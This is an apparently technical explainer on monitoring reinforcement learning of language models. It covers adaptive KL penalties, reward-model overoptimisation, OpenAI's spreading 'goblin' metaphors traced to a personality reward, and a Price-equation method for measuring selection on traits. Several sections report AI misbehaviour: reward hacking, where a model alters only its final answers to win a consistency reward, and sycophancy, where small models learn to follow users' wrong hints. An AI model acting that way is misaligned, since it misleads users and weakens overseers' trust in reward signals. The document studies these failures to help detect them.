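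Ziegler and colleagues guarded against this by rescaling each reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's answers, which was necessary because they retrained the reward model 19 times during some runs. Rescaling does not hold constant the spread of rewards on the trained model's own answers, which differ from the reference model's. In other methods, nobody can know the scale in advance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives a reward from how a teacher model changed during its own reinforcement learning, and the scale of that reward depends on a penalty weight that cannot be determined from the teacher's checkpoints. Its software therefore adapts the student's penalty weight during training.

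A developer can check for this cause by dividing the weight by the standard deviation of the rewards in each batch. If the ratio is flat, a change of scale explains the rise. If the ratio rises too, the cause may still be harmless. The starting weight may have been too low, or training may not yet have reached the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between the trained policy and the best one after 2 million continuations, and more training largely closed it. In either case, the weight should eventually level off. A ratio that keeps climbing would be more worrying, because the optimiser may have found answers that the reward model overrates. It may also have found answers that really are better. The weight can't distinguish these cases, so somebody has to read the answers or collect new human ratings.

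The ratings are also an input, and they can deteriorate. Ziegler and colleagues struggled to keep label quality high during long runs and often discovered a decline only after training had finished. Logging agreement between raters alongside the weight would help explain sudden changes in either.

The controller's effect is sometimes visible in the output, but misleading. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes PPO runs with an adaptive penalty weight in which the reward began to fall midway. The model had moved so far from the reference that the penalty term grew until it dominated the reward. Anyone who plotted only the reward could have blamed the reward model or the data.

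Adaptive weights are still in use, and their rules vary. *Pixelis* (2026), a project on models that reason about images, uses a full PID controller to hold the divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20, with a weight that may range from 0.001 to 100. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) doubles the weight when the divergence reaches 1.5 times its target and halves it when the divergence falls to two thirds of the target. The weight does not change between those limits, so a slow drift in that range would not show up in it. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) prints a rule that does the opposite, lowering the weight when the divergence is too high. Under that rule, a rising weight means that the model has moved too little. A log of the weight is therefore hard to interpret without the rule that produced it.

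### Reward and quality as the divergence grows

The controller holds the divergence at its target whether or not that target is sensible. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a model moves away from its starting point. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used the labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each proxy and scored them with both the proxy and the large model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score, treated as the true reward, rose to a peak and then fell.

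With $d=\sqrt{D}$, the curves that fitted the true reward were

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a'-b'd)$$

The first is for reinforcement learning, and the second is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. The constants $a$ and $a'$ describe the early gain, and $b$ and $b'$ describe how fast over-optimisation reduces it. Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so their peaks came later and were higher.

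The first curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The gain falls back to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. The curve is very flat near the top. With the made-up values $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the peak is at 20 nats, and the true reward is within 5 per cent of its maximum anywhere between 10 and 35 nats. Even a team that regularly paid for fresh human ratings would probably not notice the peak until well after passing it.

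Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the true reward still depended only on the divergence the model had reached, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy's score but did not measurably raise the true reward. This suggests that when a controller holds the divergence constant, a rising proxy score is poor evidence of improvement. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the optimiser's settings. They also note that their experiment leaves out another source of error, the gap between what raters choose and what people want.

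Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, which have no separate reward model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger proxies still perform better, but notes that only two language model sizes support the finding that the size of the language model matters little. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model helps, though less each time. This fits a calculation by Gao and colleagues, in which splitting a run into $k$ rounds with a new reward model for each adds $b\,d\log k$ to the true reward, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from four to eight.

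The most useful revision concerns the target itself. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a model can safely move when its reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons. In their simplified model, where true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

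where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the divergence exceeds the logarithmic term, moving further cannot raise this bound and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the limit only slowly. With 500 times as many comparisons, it rises by $\log 500$, or about 6 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best true reward grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, but growth in proportion to $M$ fitted much worse, at 0.571. The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of existing answers, so they don't show whether the formula holds when an optimiser changes the model's parameters. If it does,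 a fixed target of 10 nats could be safe with one set of ratings but too high with another, so the log should include the number of comparisons as well as the weight.

A steady divergence also does not prove steady behaviour, since it measures distance and not direction. Gao and colleagues note that very small, well-targeted changes could alter a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes one way this can happen when the reward depends on whether a model's final answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. The penalty is summed over all the tokens, and the final answer takes up only a few, so changing those few and leaving the reasoning alone raises the reward with the least penalty. If training shifts the last five tokens of a 500-token response by 1 nat each, the average divergence per token rises by only 0.01 nats.

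### A controller for the balance of the reward

A newer controller monitors how much each of several learned dimensions contributes to the variation in answers' scores, which is more specific than distance. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual reward model, which gives each answer one number, with a preference model that compares answers on three learned dimensions. These correspond only roughly to qualities people would name, such as helpfulness against verbosity. The language model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the preference model scores each answer against the other seven on every dimension. Software then calculates each dimension's share of the total variance in the scores.

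If training starts to exploit one dimension, that dimension's share of the variance should grow. The drift score measures how far the current shares $q_l$ have moved from the shares $q_l^0$ at the start:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{3} q_l\,\log\frac{q_l}{q_l^{0}}$$

This score is also a KL divergence, but it compares two sets of three variance shares instead of two language models. The controller acts when the score exceeds 0.2. If the shares start out equal, one dimension has to grow from a third of the variance to about 64 per cent to reach that threshold.

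The controller then lowers the reward weight of any dimension that has grown and raises the weight of any that has shrunk. It also multiplies the KL penalty weight by 1.5 at each update, from a normal value of 0.01 up to a ceiling of 0.20. Below the threshold, all these weights return towards normal by 1 per cent per update. The penalty weight can reach its ceiling in eight updates but takes about 300 to return to normal.

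Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, for five epochs (passes through the prompts) with and without the controller. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts. Another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, judges whether each answer is better than a reference answer. The table gives the percentage of wins, adjusted for answer length.

| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
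|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | off | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |
| 2 billion parameters | on | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |
| 8 billion parameters | off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| 8 billion parameters | on | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

Without the controller, the win rate rises and then falls, much like the curves of Gao and colleagues, but with the controller it stays near its peak. A simple win rate over 805 prompts has a standard deviation of nearly 2 percentage points, so the gaps of 9 and 11 points at epoch 5 are hard to attribute to chance. The uncontrolled run's 2-point lead at epoch 2, with the larger preference model, may well be noise.

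The controller's earlier gains are harder to explain. At the end of epoch 3, the uncontrolled runs had drift scores of 0.11 and 0.18, both below the threshold of 0.2, yet the controlled runs were already about 4 points ahead. In a separate test with the threshold at 0.4, the controlled run finished nearly 3 points ahead of the uncontrolled one, whose drift score ended at only 0.11. The score may have briefly risen above the threshold at times mid-training, or part of the difference may be variation between runs. A log of the interventions would settle this, but Umer and colleagues do not publish one.

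Such a log would also show persistent pressure in the reward that the drift score can hide. With the controller on, the score finished epoch 3 at 0.03 and 0.05, which looks like a healthy run. But if the controller had to hold down the same dimension repeatedly, there was a persistent pressure that somebody should investigate. If the interventions also became more frequent, the pressure was growing. The software would have to record each intervention as it happens, because the final weights lose half of any correction within about 70 updates. Ziegler's weight, by contrast, keeps the sum of its past corrections.

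A shift in the balance of the reward can be a legitimate result of learning, so even a full log would need careful reading. When Umer and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.05, the win rate after three epochs was 52.44, slightly worse than with no controller. They think the controller at this threshold pulled the model back towards its starting profile before it could learn which dimension mattered for the prompts. The controller also cannot respond to anything outside the preference model's three dimensions. Umer and colleagues give no proof that the loop will always settle.

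### Training without a KL penalty

RLHF still typically includes a KL penalty, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Practice is more mixed in RLVR, where a program checks the answers. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common weight, and *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) uses 0.001. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets the weight to zero, citing earlier findings that the penalty can do harm when the reward is exact. These examples are too few to show how often researchers leave the penalty out.

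The evidence on whether the penalty helps is also mixed. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a small model using GRPO and found an average accuracy on mathematics problems of 53.4 per cent with the penalty and 54.0 per cent without it. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without the penalty in experiments where rewards were rare. Those experiments trained models from scratch and penalised distance from the model that had produced the latest answers, so they provide little evidence about a penalty tied to a fixed reference. *expo* (2026) varies the penalty's weight with the model's accuracy on each batch.

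The penalty also affects tone and wording. In the formula for the best policy, every correct answer has the same reward, so the probabilities of correct answers all grow by the same factor and keep the ratios they had in the reference model. If the reference model wrote two formal correct solutions for every casual one, the best policy does too. With a weight of zero, every mixture of correct answers is equally good, and nothing pulls tone and wording back if they drift. A very small weight does pull them back, but perhaps too weakly to matter in a short run.

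Developers who train without the penalty can still measure the divergence from the starting model. Because nothing corrects the divergence during training, its plot shows the model's full movement. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so growth alone does not indicate a problem.

The clipping in PPO and GRPO is another correction to log. Both methods compare each new probability with the one the model gave when it wrote the answer, and they stop pushing that probability further once the ratio between the two leaves a narrow range. *KLip-PPO* (2026) shows that clipping has the same effect as a KL penalty with a separate weight for every sample, which is zero inside the range. The share of clipped samples is therefore a rough substitute for the missing weight. But clipping only limits movement away from a recent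 version of the model, so it allows many small steps in the same direction.

Some runs also control entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. *EntroPIC* (2025) holds entropy at a target with a controller that combines the latest error with a running total of past errors. When entropy is on target, the latest error is zero, but the running total still provides the correction needed to keep it there.

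## The spread of goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models

Between November 2025 and April 2026, the models behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. Examples in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) include "sensible little goblin" and "ovens are filthy little goblins". The habit did little harm, but OpenAI investigated it and published the results in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Nothing held the use of the word "goblin" steady, whereas in the reactor and in training with an adjustable penalty, a correction hides the drift. Anyone who counted goblins could have seen the number rise, but for a long time almost nobody did.

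### How the habit grew

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, and says the habit may have started earlier.

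GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise, which users noticed too. In March 2026, pants2 posted *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* on the forum Hacker News. OpenAI began a second investigation and this time found a cause, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately. After its release in late April, the model used the creature words even more than GPT-5.4 had.

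### Why routine monitoring missed it

OpenAI reports that no drop in an evaluation score or spike in a training metric revealed the goblin metaphors as they spread. An answer that mentions a "little goblin" can be as correct and useful as one that doesn't, and a person who reads only that answer may find it charming.

A limit on the KL divergence would not have helped either. OpenAI's text gives the increase but not the starting rate, so suppose that one response in 10,000 contained the word before the rise. A rise of 175 per cent, which makes the word 2.75 times as common, would then require a divergence of only about 0.0001 nats per response. Even a hundredfold rise would require only about 0.04 nats, while Ziegler and colleagues allowed their models 6 to 10.

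At that starting rate, an evaluation with 500 prompts is too small to detect the rise, because it would contain on average 0.05 mentions of "goblin" before the rise and 0.14 after it. A sample of 100,000 responses from real traffic would contain about 10 mentions before the rise, give or take 3, and 27 or 28 after it, so a control chart would very probably raise an alarm at the first reading. Detecting the smaller rise in "gremlin" would require a sample of perhaps a million responses.

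So output-only monitoring could have detected this drift if someone had charted the right word. That word is hard to know in advance, and OpenAI counted uses of "goblin" because one researcher had noticed a few. A team could chart every word, but with 50,000 words and three-sigma limits it should expect about 135 false alarms at every check. It would also get many alarms for real but unimportant changes, because people's vocabulary changes with the news and developers change a model's style on purpose.

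### From the Nerdy personality to its reward

The second investigation first examined where the word "goblin" appeared. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for an enthusiastic mentor who uses playful language to puncture pretension. According to OpenAI, this personality produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that the word would have been spread more evenly if the models were just following an internet trend.

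This narrowed the search but did not yet show that training was a cause. A model never rewarded for goblins might still mention them when told to be playful, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the pattern. But the word had become more common from one release to the next, which made OpenAI suspect that training for the personalities was increasing its use.

OpenAI next examined the rewards. During reinforcement learning, a model typically writes several answers to the same task, so OpenAI used Codex to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Keeping the task the same matters because answers to some tasks, such as requests for fantasy stories, are more likely to mention goblins and may also earn unusually high or low scores, whether or not the reward favours the word itself.

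The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out at once. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI does not state how much higher the scores were or how many datasets there were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, with creature words scoring higher in 16 of them. If creature words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, a result of 16 or more out of 21 would come up about 1.3 per cent of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher, because OpenAI singled out this reward after looking at several, but a larger number of datasets would make chance a much less likely explanation.

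The comparison cannot show that the reward responded to the word "goblin" itself, because jokey answers are more likely both to contain goblins and to score well on playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. Soubki and colleagues show with a general equation that a trait spreads whenever it tends to occur in the outputs that training makes more probable, so goblins would spread in either case. But the remedy depends on what the reward favoured. If it favoured jokiness in general, removing the goblins from the data while keeping the reward would still let other verbal tics spread.

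OpenAI doesn't explain what produced the reward scores or why the first goblins appeared. Mother Jones describes the rewards as rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI mentions only a reward signal. The reward can't account for the first goblins, because it can only amplify a word that the model already uses occasionally. A commenter in the thread that pants2 started pointed out that engineers have long used phrases like "gremlins in the machine" for hidden, unpredictable complexity. Such text in the pretraining data seems a plausible source, though nobody has tested this.

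Looking at rewards and outputs together identified a likely cause within one investigation, but only months after people had first noticed the habit. Software could run the same comparison during training for every word in the vocabulary, and might have flagged "goblin" before any user saw it. It would also have flagged many words that a nerdy, playful character ought to use more often, so someone would still have had to read the list and decide which words were unwanted. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and this may make the process more systematic.

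### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to responses with it. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt during training to see whether the habit was transferring. Both rates grew by nearly the same proportion.

Equal relative growth can look very unequal on a plot. If the rate with the Nerdy prompt rose from 4 to 12 per cent, the rate without it might rise from 0.05 to 0.15 per cent. Both have tripled, but the second increase is only one extra response in a thousand. Developers who know where a reward applies can chart those responses separately. With a ratio of 78 to 1 between the two rates, a chart of Nerdy responses would need only about one seventy-eighth as many responses as a chart of the other responses to detect the same relative change.

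OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training, and that caution seems right. The same parameters produce the answers in both conditions, so an update that makes goblins more probable in one can easily do so in the other. But we would also expect the two rates to grow in parallel if some other reward or a batch of training data had raised both. OpenAI could have tested this by repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, but it does not report such a run.

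### The loop through reused training data

The reward acts within one training run, but OpenAI also describes a slower loop that carries the habit into later training. Reinforcement learning rewards playful answers, some of which contain goblins, and the model starts to mention goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's answers as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which makes goblins more probable even if playfulness is no longer rewarded.

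When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become similar tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A word count alone would have treated frogs and pigeons alike, so telling them apart required looking at the context.

A small model shows how the two causes work together. Let $p_n$ be the share of answers that contain the word in the $n$th generation of a model:

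$$p_{n+1}=m\,g\,p_n+(1-m)\,h$$

Here $g$ is the factor by which the reward multiplies the word's frequency, $m$ is the share of the fine-tuning data that the previous model wrote, and $h$ is the word's frequency in the rest of the data. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that a fine-tuned model uses the word exactly as often as it appears in the fine-tuning data. If $m=0.8$ and $g=1.5$, the word becomes at least 20 per cent more common with every generation. If developers then remove the reward, so that $g=1$, the excess over $h$ shrinks by only a fifth per generation, so removing the habit quickly requires cleaning the data as well.

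It is hard to tell how much this loop contributed. The search found the words in the data, but it does not show how many of GPT-5.5's goblin metaphors came from that data. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI knew the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have affected it directly, and OpenAI does not separate the two effects.

Even so, the fine-tuning data is useful to check because developers can search it before training starts, when the trained model's answers don't yet exist. Once OpenAI had identified the word "goblin", it found a family of related tics just by searching the data.

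### What the remedies did

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. This drop is not evidence that the model had changed. If two thirds of the mentions come from one personality and its users switch to the ordinary style, total mentions should fall by about two thirds even if the model's parameters stay the same.

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins from later training and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. Both measures address causes that the investigation had identified, and the small model above suggests that both were necessary. They came too late for GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop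 randomly talking* (2026) quotes an OpenAI engineer's reply to a user who posted an example: "I thought we fixed this sorry". OpenAI's report gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the two changes, so it does not show whether they worked.

OpenAI resorted to a prompt instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the full instruction, which tells the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. The instruction does not change the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it.

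The instruction resembles the operator's hand adjustments in the reactor. A count of goblins in Codex after the fix would underestimate the model's tendency to produce them, but the instruction itself shows that OpenAI had something to suppress. Outsiders who found it in the Codex files that OpenAI had posted on GitHub drew the same conclusion. Wired reported the instruction on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

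### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Nearly everything known about the cause comes from OpenAI. It has not published the training outputs and their scores, so outsiders cannot repeat its comparison of rewards. They can check the models' outputs, and the evaluation site Arena.ai found an increase in "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" in GPT-5.5. *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* adds that the increase was especially noticeable when the model was not in its high-thinking mode. This supports OpenAI's account of the habit but does not show whether the Nerdy reward caused it.

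Another outside test suggested the wrong explanation. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, published on the forum LessWrong the day after a post on X drew attention to the Codex instruction, reports the answers of five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, to simple questions asked ten times each. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", it never chose "goblin", although GPT-5.2 did so eight times out of ten. The five models' 50 answers to an open question about fantasy and adventure contained only two mentions of goblins. The writer took these results as evidence against RLHF as the cause and leaned slightly towards the idea that coding personas lead the models to mention goblins.

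OpenAI's report helps explain why the test found so little. The models used creatures as metaphors while explaining something else, and questions that ask for a creature or a favourite word are unlikely to prompt such metaphors. The writer also ran every test at the high reasoning setting, where Arena.ai had found the increase less noticeable. Ten answers per question are far too few to detect a habit that might appear once in several hundred responses.

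## Measuring the selection pressure on a trait at each training step

OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward only after users had noticed them. It did so by comparing the scores of answers with and without the creature words. Developers could make a related comparison after every update, for any trait they know how to score. The method is based on an equation George Price published in 1970 for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next under natural selection. Soubki and colleagues derive the same equation for the training of language models and test it on small ones.

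### The Price equation for one update

Let $P_t(x,a)$ be the probability that prompt $x$ comes up and the model at step $t$ gives answer $a$. Let $s_t(x,a)$ be the trait score of that pair, for example 1 if the answer contains a joke and 0 if it doesn't. The level of the trait, $T_t$, is the average of $s_t$ over all pairs, weighted by their probabilities. An update changes the probabilities, and the ratio

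$$w_t(x,a)=\frac{P_{t+1}(x,a)}{P_t(x,a)}$$

is the factor by which it changes each one. If an answer becomes 2 per cent more probable, its ratio is 1.02.

To average anything over the new model's answers, we can average it over the old model's answers after multiplying by $w_t$. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the old model's answers, the change in the trait's level is

$$\begin{aligned}T_{t+1}-T_t&=\mathbb{E}[w_t\,s_{t+1}]-\mathbb{E}[s_t]\\&=\mathbb{E}[w_t\,s_t]-\mathbb{E}[s_t]+\mathbb{E}[w_t\,(s_{t+1}-s_t)]\\&=\operatorname{Cov}(w_t,s_t)+\mathbb{E}[w_t\,(s_{t+1}-s_t)]\end{aligned}$$

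The last line uses the fact that $w_t$ averages exactly 1, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The equation is an identity for any reward and any optimiser, provided the old model could already have produced every answer the new one can.

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when the update has favoured answers with the trait, whether or not the reward depends on the trait. Suppose that 40 per cent of a model's answers are correct, 10 per cent contain a joke, and 80 per cent of the answers with jokes are correct. The reward depends only on correctness, and one update makes every correct answer 6 per cent more probable and every wrong one 4 per cent less probable. The share of answers with jokes becomes $0.08\times1.06+0.02\times0.96$, or 10.4 per cent. If jokes had been equally common in correct and wrong answers, their share would have stayed at 10 per cent.

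Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking and compare it to an experiment by the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev. Starting in 1959, Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations some also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues define a hitchhiker as a trait that the reward does not explicitly target and whose selection term, averaged over the run, is not zero. Taken literally, that covers almost every trait, since chance alone will move most of them a little. In practice, one would have to check whether the average is larger than its margin of error.

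The second term is the transmission term, which measures how much the scores of the answers have changed. It is zero when the score depends only on the text and the scoring rule stays the same, because an answer then gets the same flattery score whichever checkpoint wrote it. It can be nonzero when the score comes from the model's internal activations, which training can change even for the same text. It can also be nonzero when the scoring method changes. If developers use another language model to score flattery and replace it halfway through the run, the measured level may jump even though no answer has become more or less probable.

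For a trait of the text scored by a fixed rule, the selection term is the whole change in the trait's level. A perfect record of the output would contain all the same information. The advantage of the selection term is that it can measure a very small change more precisely.

### Estimating the selection term from two checkpoints

Nobody can list all the answers a language model might give, so the covariance has to come from a sample. Soubki and colleagues save a checkpoint after every update and have the earlier of two neighbouring checkpoints answer a fixed set of test prompts. They score each answer for the trait. Then they feed the same answer, token by token, through both checkpoints and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that each gives to the tokens. The difference between the two sums is $\log w$. The estimate from $N$ answers is

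$$\widehat{\operatorname{Cov}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_i s_i-\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\Big)\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N s_i\Big)$$

In this procedure, the later checkpoint only assigns probabilities to existing text, which is much faster than generating new text.

How the model samples its answers matters to anyone copying the method. Many systems discard the least probable tokens before choosing one, so the probability of an answer is no longer the product of the model's token probabilities. Soubki and colleagues sampled without this cut-off.

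The covariance also has to be estimated on new answers. An update tends to raise the probability of the particular well-rewarded answers it was computed from, so a covariance estimated on those answers would exaggerate the update's effect on answers in general.

The average of $w$ should be 1. If the sample average is far from 1, the sample has probably missed many of the answers that the later checkpoint prefers, and more data is needed before the covariance can be trusted.

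### Counting compared with the covariance

Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers have some trait, and every update makes those answers 1 per cent more likely. The first update raises their share only from 1 to 1.01 per cent, but after 100 updates it is $1\%\times1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7 per cent.

The obvious way to measure that first change is to draw $n$ answers from each of the two checkpoints and count how many show the trait. If the trait appears in a share $p=0.01$ of answers, each measured share has a variance of about $p(1-p)/n$, so the difference between them has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. For a change of 0.0001 to equal two standard errors, each checkpoint has to supply about 8 million answers.

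Chance affects the covariance much less because both checkpoints evaluate the same answers. If every answer with the trait has a ratio of exactly 1.01, and all the others share a ratio just below 1, the only uncertainty left is how many answers in the sample have the trait. In that case, about 400 answers are enough, of which four would have the trait.

Real ratios vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the trait. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that extra variation, and $g$ is the gain per update (0.01 here), the number of answers needed is roughly

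$$n\approx\frac{4(1-p)}{p}\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{g^2}\right)$$

For $\sigma=0.1$ this gives about 40,000. The third and fourth rows of the table use more realistic values from Soubki and colleagues' experiment on arithmetic word problems, in which samples of 512 answers were worth between 369 and 485 equally weighted ones. That corresponds to a standard deviation of $w$ between about 0.24 and 0.62.

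| Standard deviation of $w$ unrelated to the trait | Answers needed with the covariance | Saving compared with counting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 20,000-fold |
| 0.1 | 40,000 | 200-fold |
| 0.24 | 230,000 | 35-fold |
| 0.62 | 1.5 million | 5-fold |

These figures assume independent answers, error-free scoring and the same extra variation in $w$ with and without the trait. Two standard errors is also a lenient standard, because a true change of that size would fall short of a two-standard-error alarm limit about half the time.

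Long answers are a more serious difficulty. The ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so it varies more in longer answers. The word problems allowed at most 256 tokens. If $\log w$ has a standard deviation of 0.3 at 250 tokens, and the changes to different tokens are independent, then estimating the covariance takes as many answers as counting at about 3,000 tokens, and more beyond that. Smaller updates would raise this length, but many models trained to reason write thousands of tokens before reaching a conclusion, and the method may save nothing for them.

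Measuring the pressure at every update may not be necessary, because drift adds up over many updates and counting can detect the total with relatively few answers. In this example, about 500 answers from the first checkpoint and 500 from the hundredth would show the rise from 1 to 2.7 per cent at two standard errors. The covariance helps to catch the change early and to find the updates responsible for it. With 40,000 answers per checkpoint and $\sigma=0.1$, it can detect the pressure after one update, while counting requires checkpoints about 14 updates apart. Detecting it sooner could matter if developers changed a reward or a batch of data between those checkpoints.

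### A table of answers and a user's hints

Soubki and colleagues' simplest experiment replaces the language model with a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. They gave every answer a hidden quality that determined how likely it was to earn a reward, and gave some answers a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 updates with GRPO, the trait became more common where the correlation was positive and less common where it was negative. The sum of the selection terms matched the change exactly, as it must, because with only 8,192 possible prompt-answer pairs the covariance can be computed without sampling.

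The table is more informative about sampling error. The accumulated estimate ended within 0.0052 (about half a percentage point) of the true change with 64 or more sampled answers per update, but was off by up to 2.4 percentage points with fewer.

For a test on a real model, Soubki and colleagues trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. A typical question asked for $(36+22)\times6$ and offered four answers. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In five versions of the training, the prompt also contained a hint from the user, such as a remark that another person suggested D. The hint did not affect the reward, and it was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the version. A sixth version had no hints. Each version ran three times with different random seeds, for 100 updates per run. In each update,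 the model answered each of 16 questions eight times.

The trait was sycophancy, here meaning a tendency to follow a user's wrong suggestion. A model that is bad at arithmetic will sometimes pick the suggested answer by accident, so counting agreements would overstate sycophancy. Soubki and colleagues instead used 512 fixed test questions, each with two versions that suggested different wrong answers. They measured how much more often the model chose a given wrong answer when the user suggested it than when the user suggested the other one. The result is 0 for a model that ignores suggestions and 1 for a model that always follows them.

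Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other three versions, the hint's effect ended close to zero. The accumulated selection terms, each estimated from 1,024 answers to each version of the questions, agreed with separate direct measurements to within 0.033 when averaged over the three seeds. An error of that size is small compared with a change of nearly 1, but it could be as large as the change itself in the versions where hardly anything changed.

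The dividing line falls between 25 and 50 per cent because, with four options, guessing is right a quarter of the time, so copying a hint that is right equally often earns no more. Copying a more accurate hint does earn more, especially for a very small model limited to answers of at most 16 tokens, which leaves little room for working anything out. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen a healthy rise. With hints that are right 90 per cent of the time, a model that always copies them earns an average reward of 0.9 without doing any arithmetic.

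This also means that sycophancy was not a pure hitchhiker in the experiment, because copying the hint helped produce correct answers, whereas floppy ears did nothing to make the foxes tame. Soubki and colleagues distinguish hitchhiking from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward. Their definition of hitchhiking requires only that the reward does not explicitly target the trait, so it covers both traits that help produce correct answers and traits that merely accompany them. The selection term is the same in either case, but the remedies differ. Making the hints less reliable removes the advantage of copying them, but this kind of remedy would not work on a tic that gives the model no advantage.

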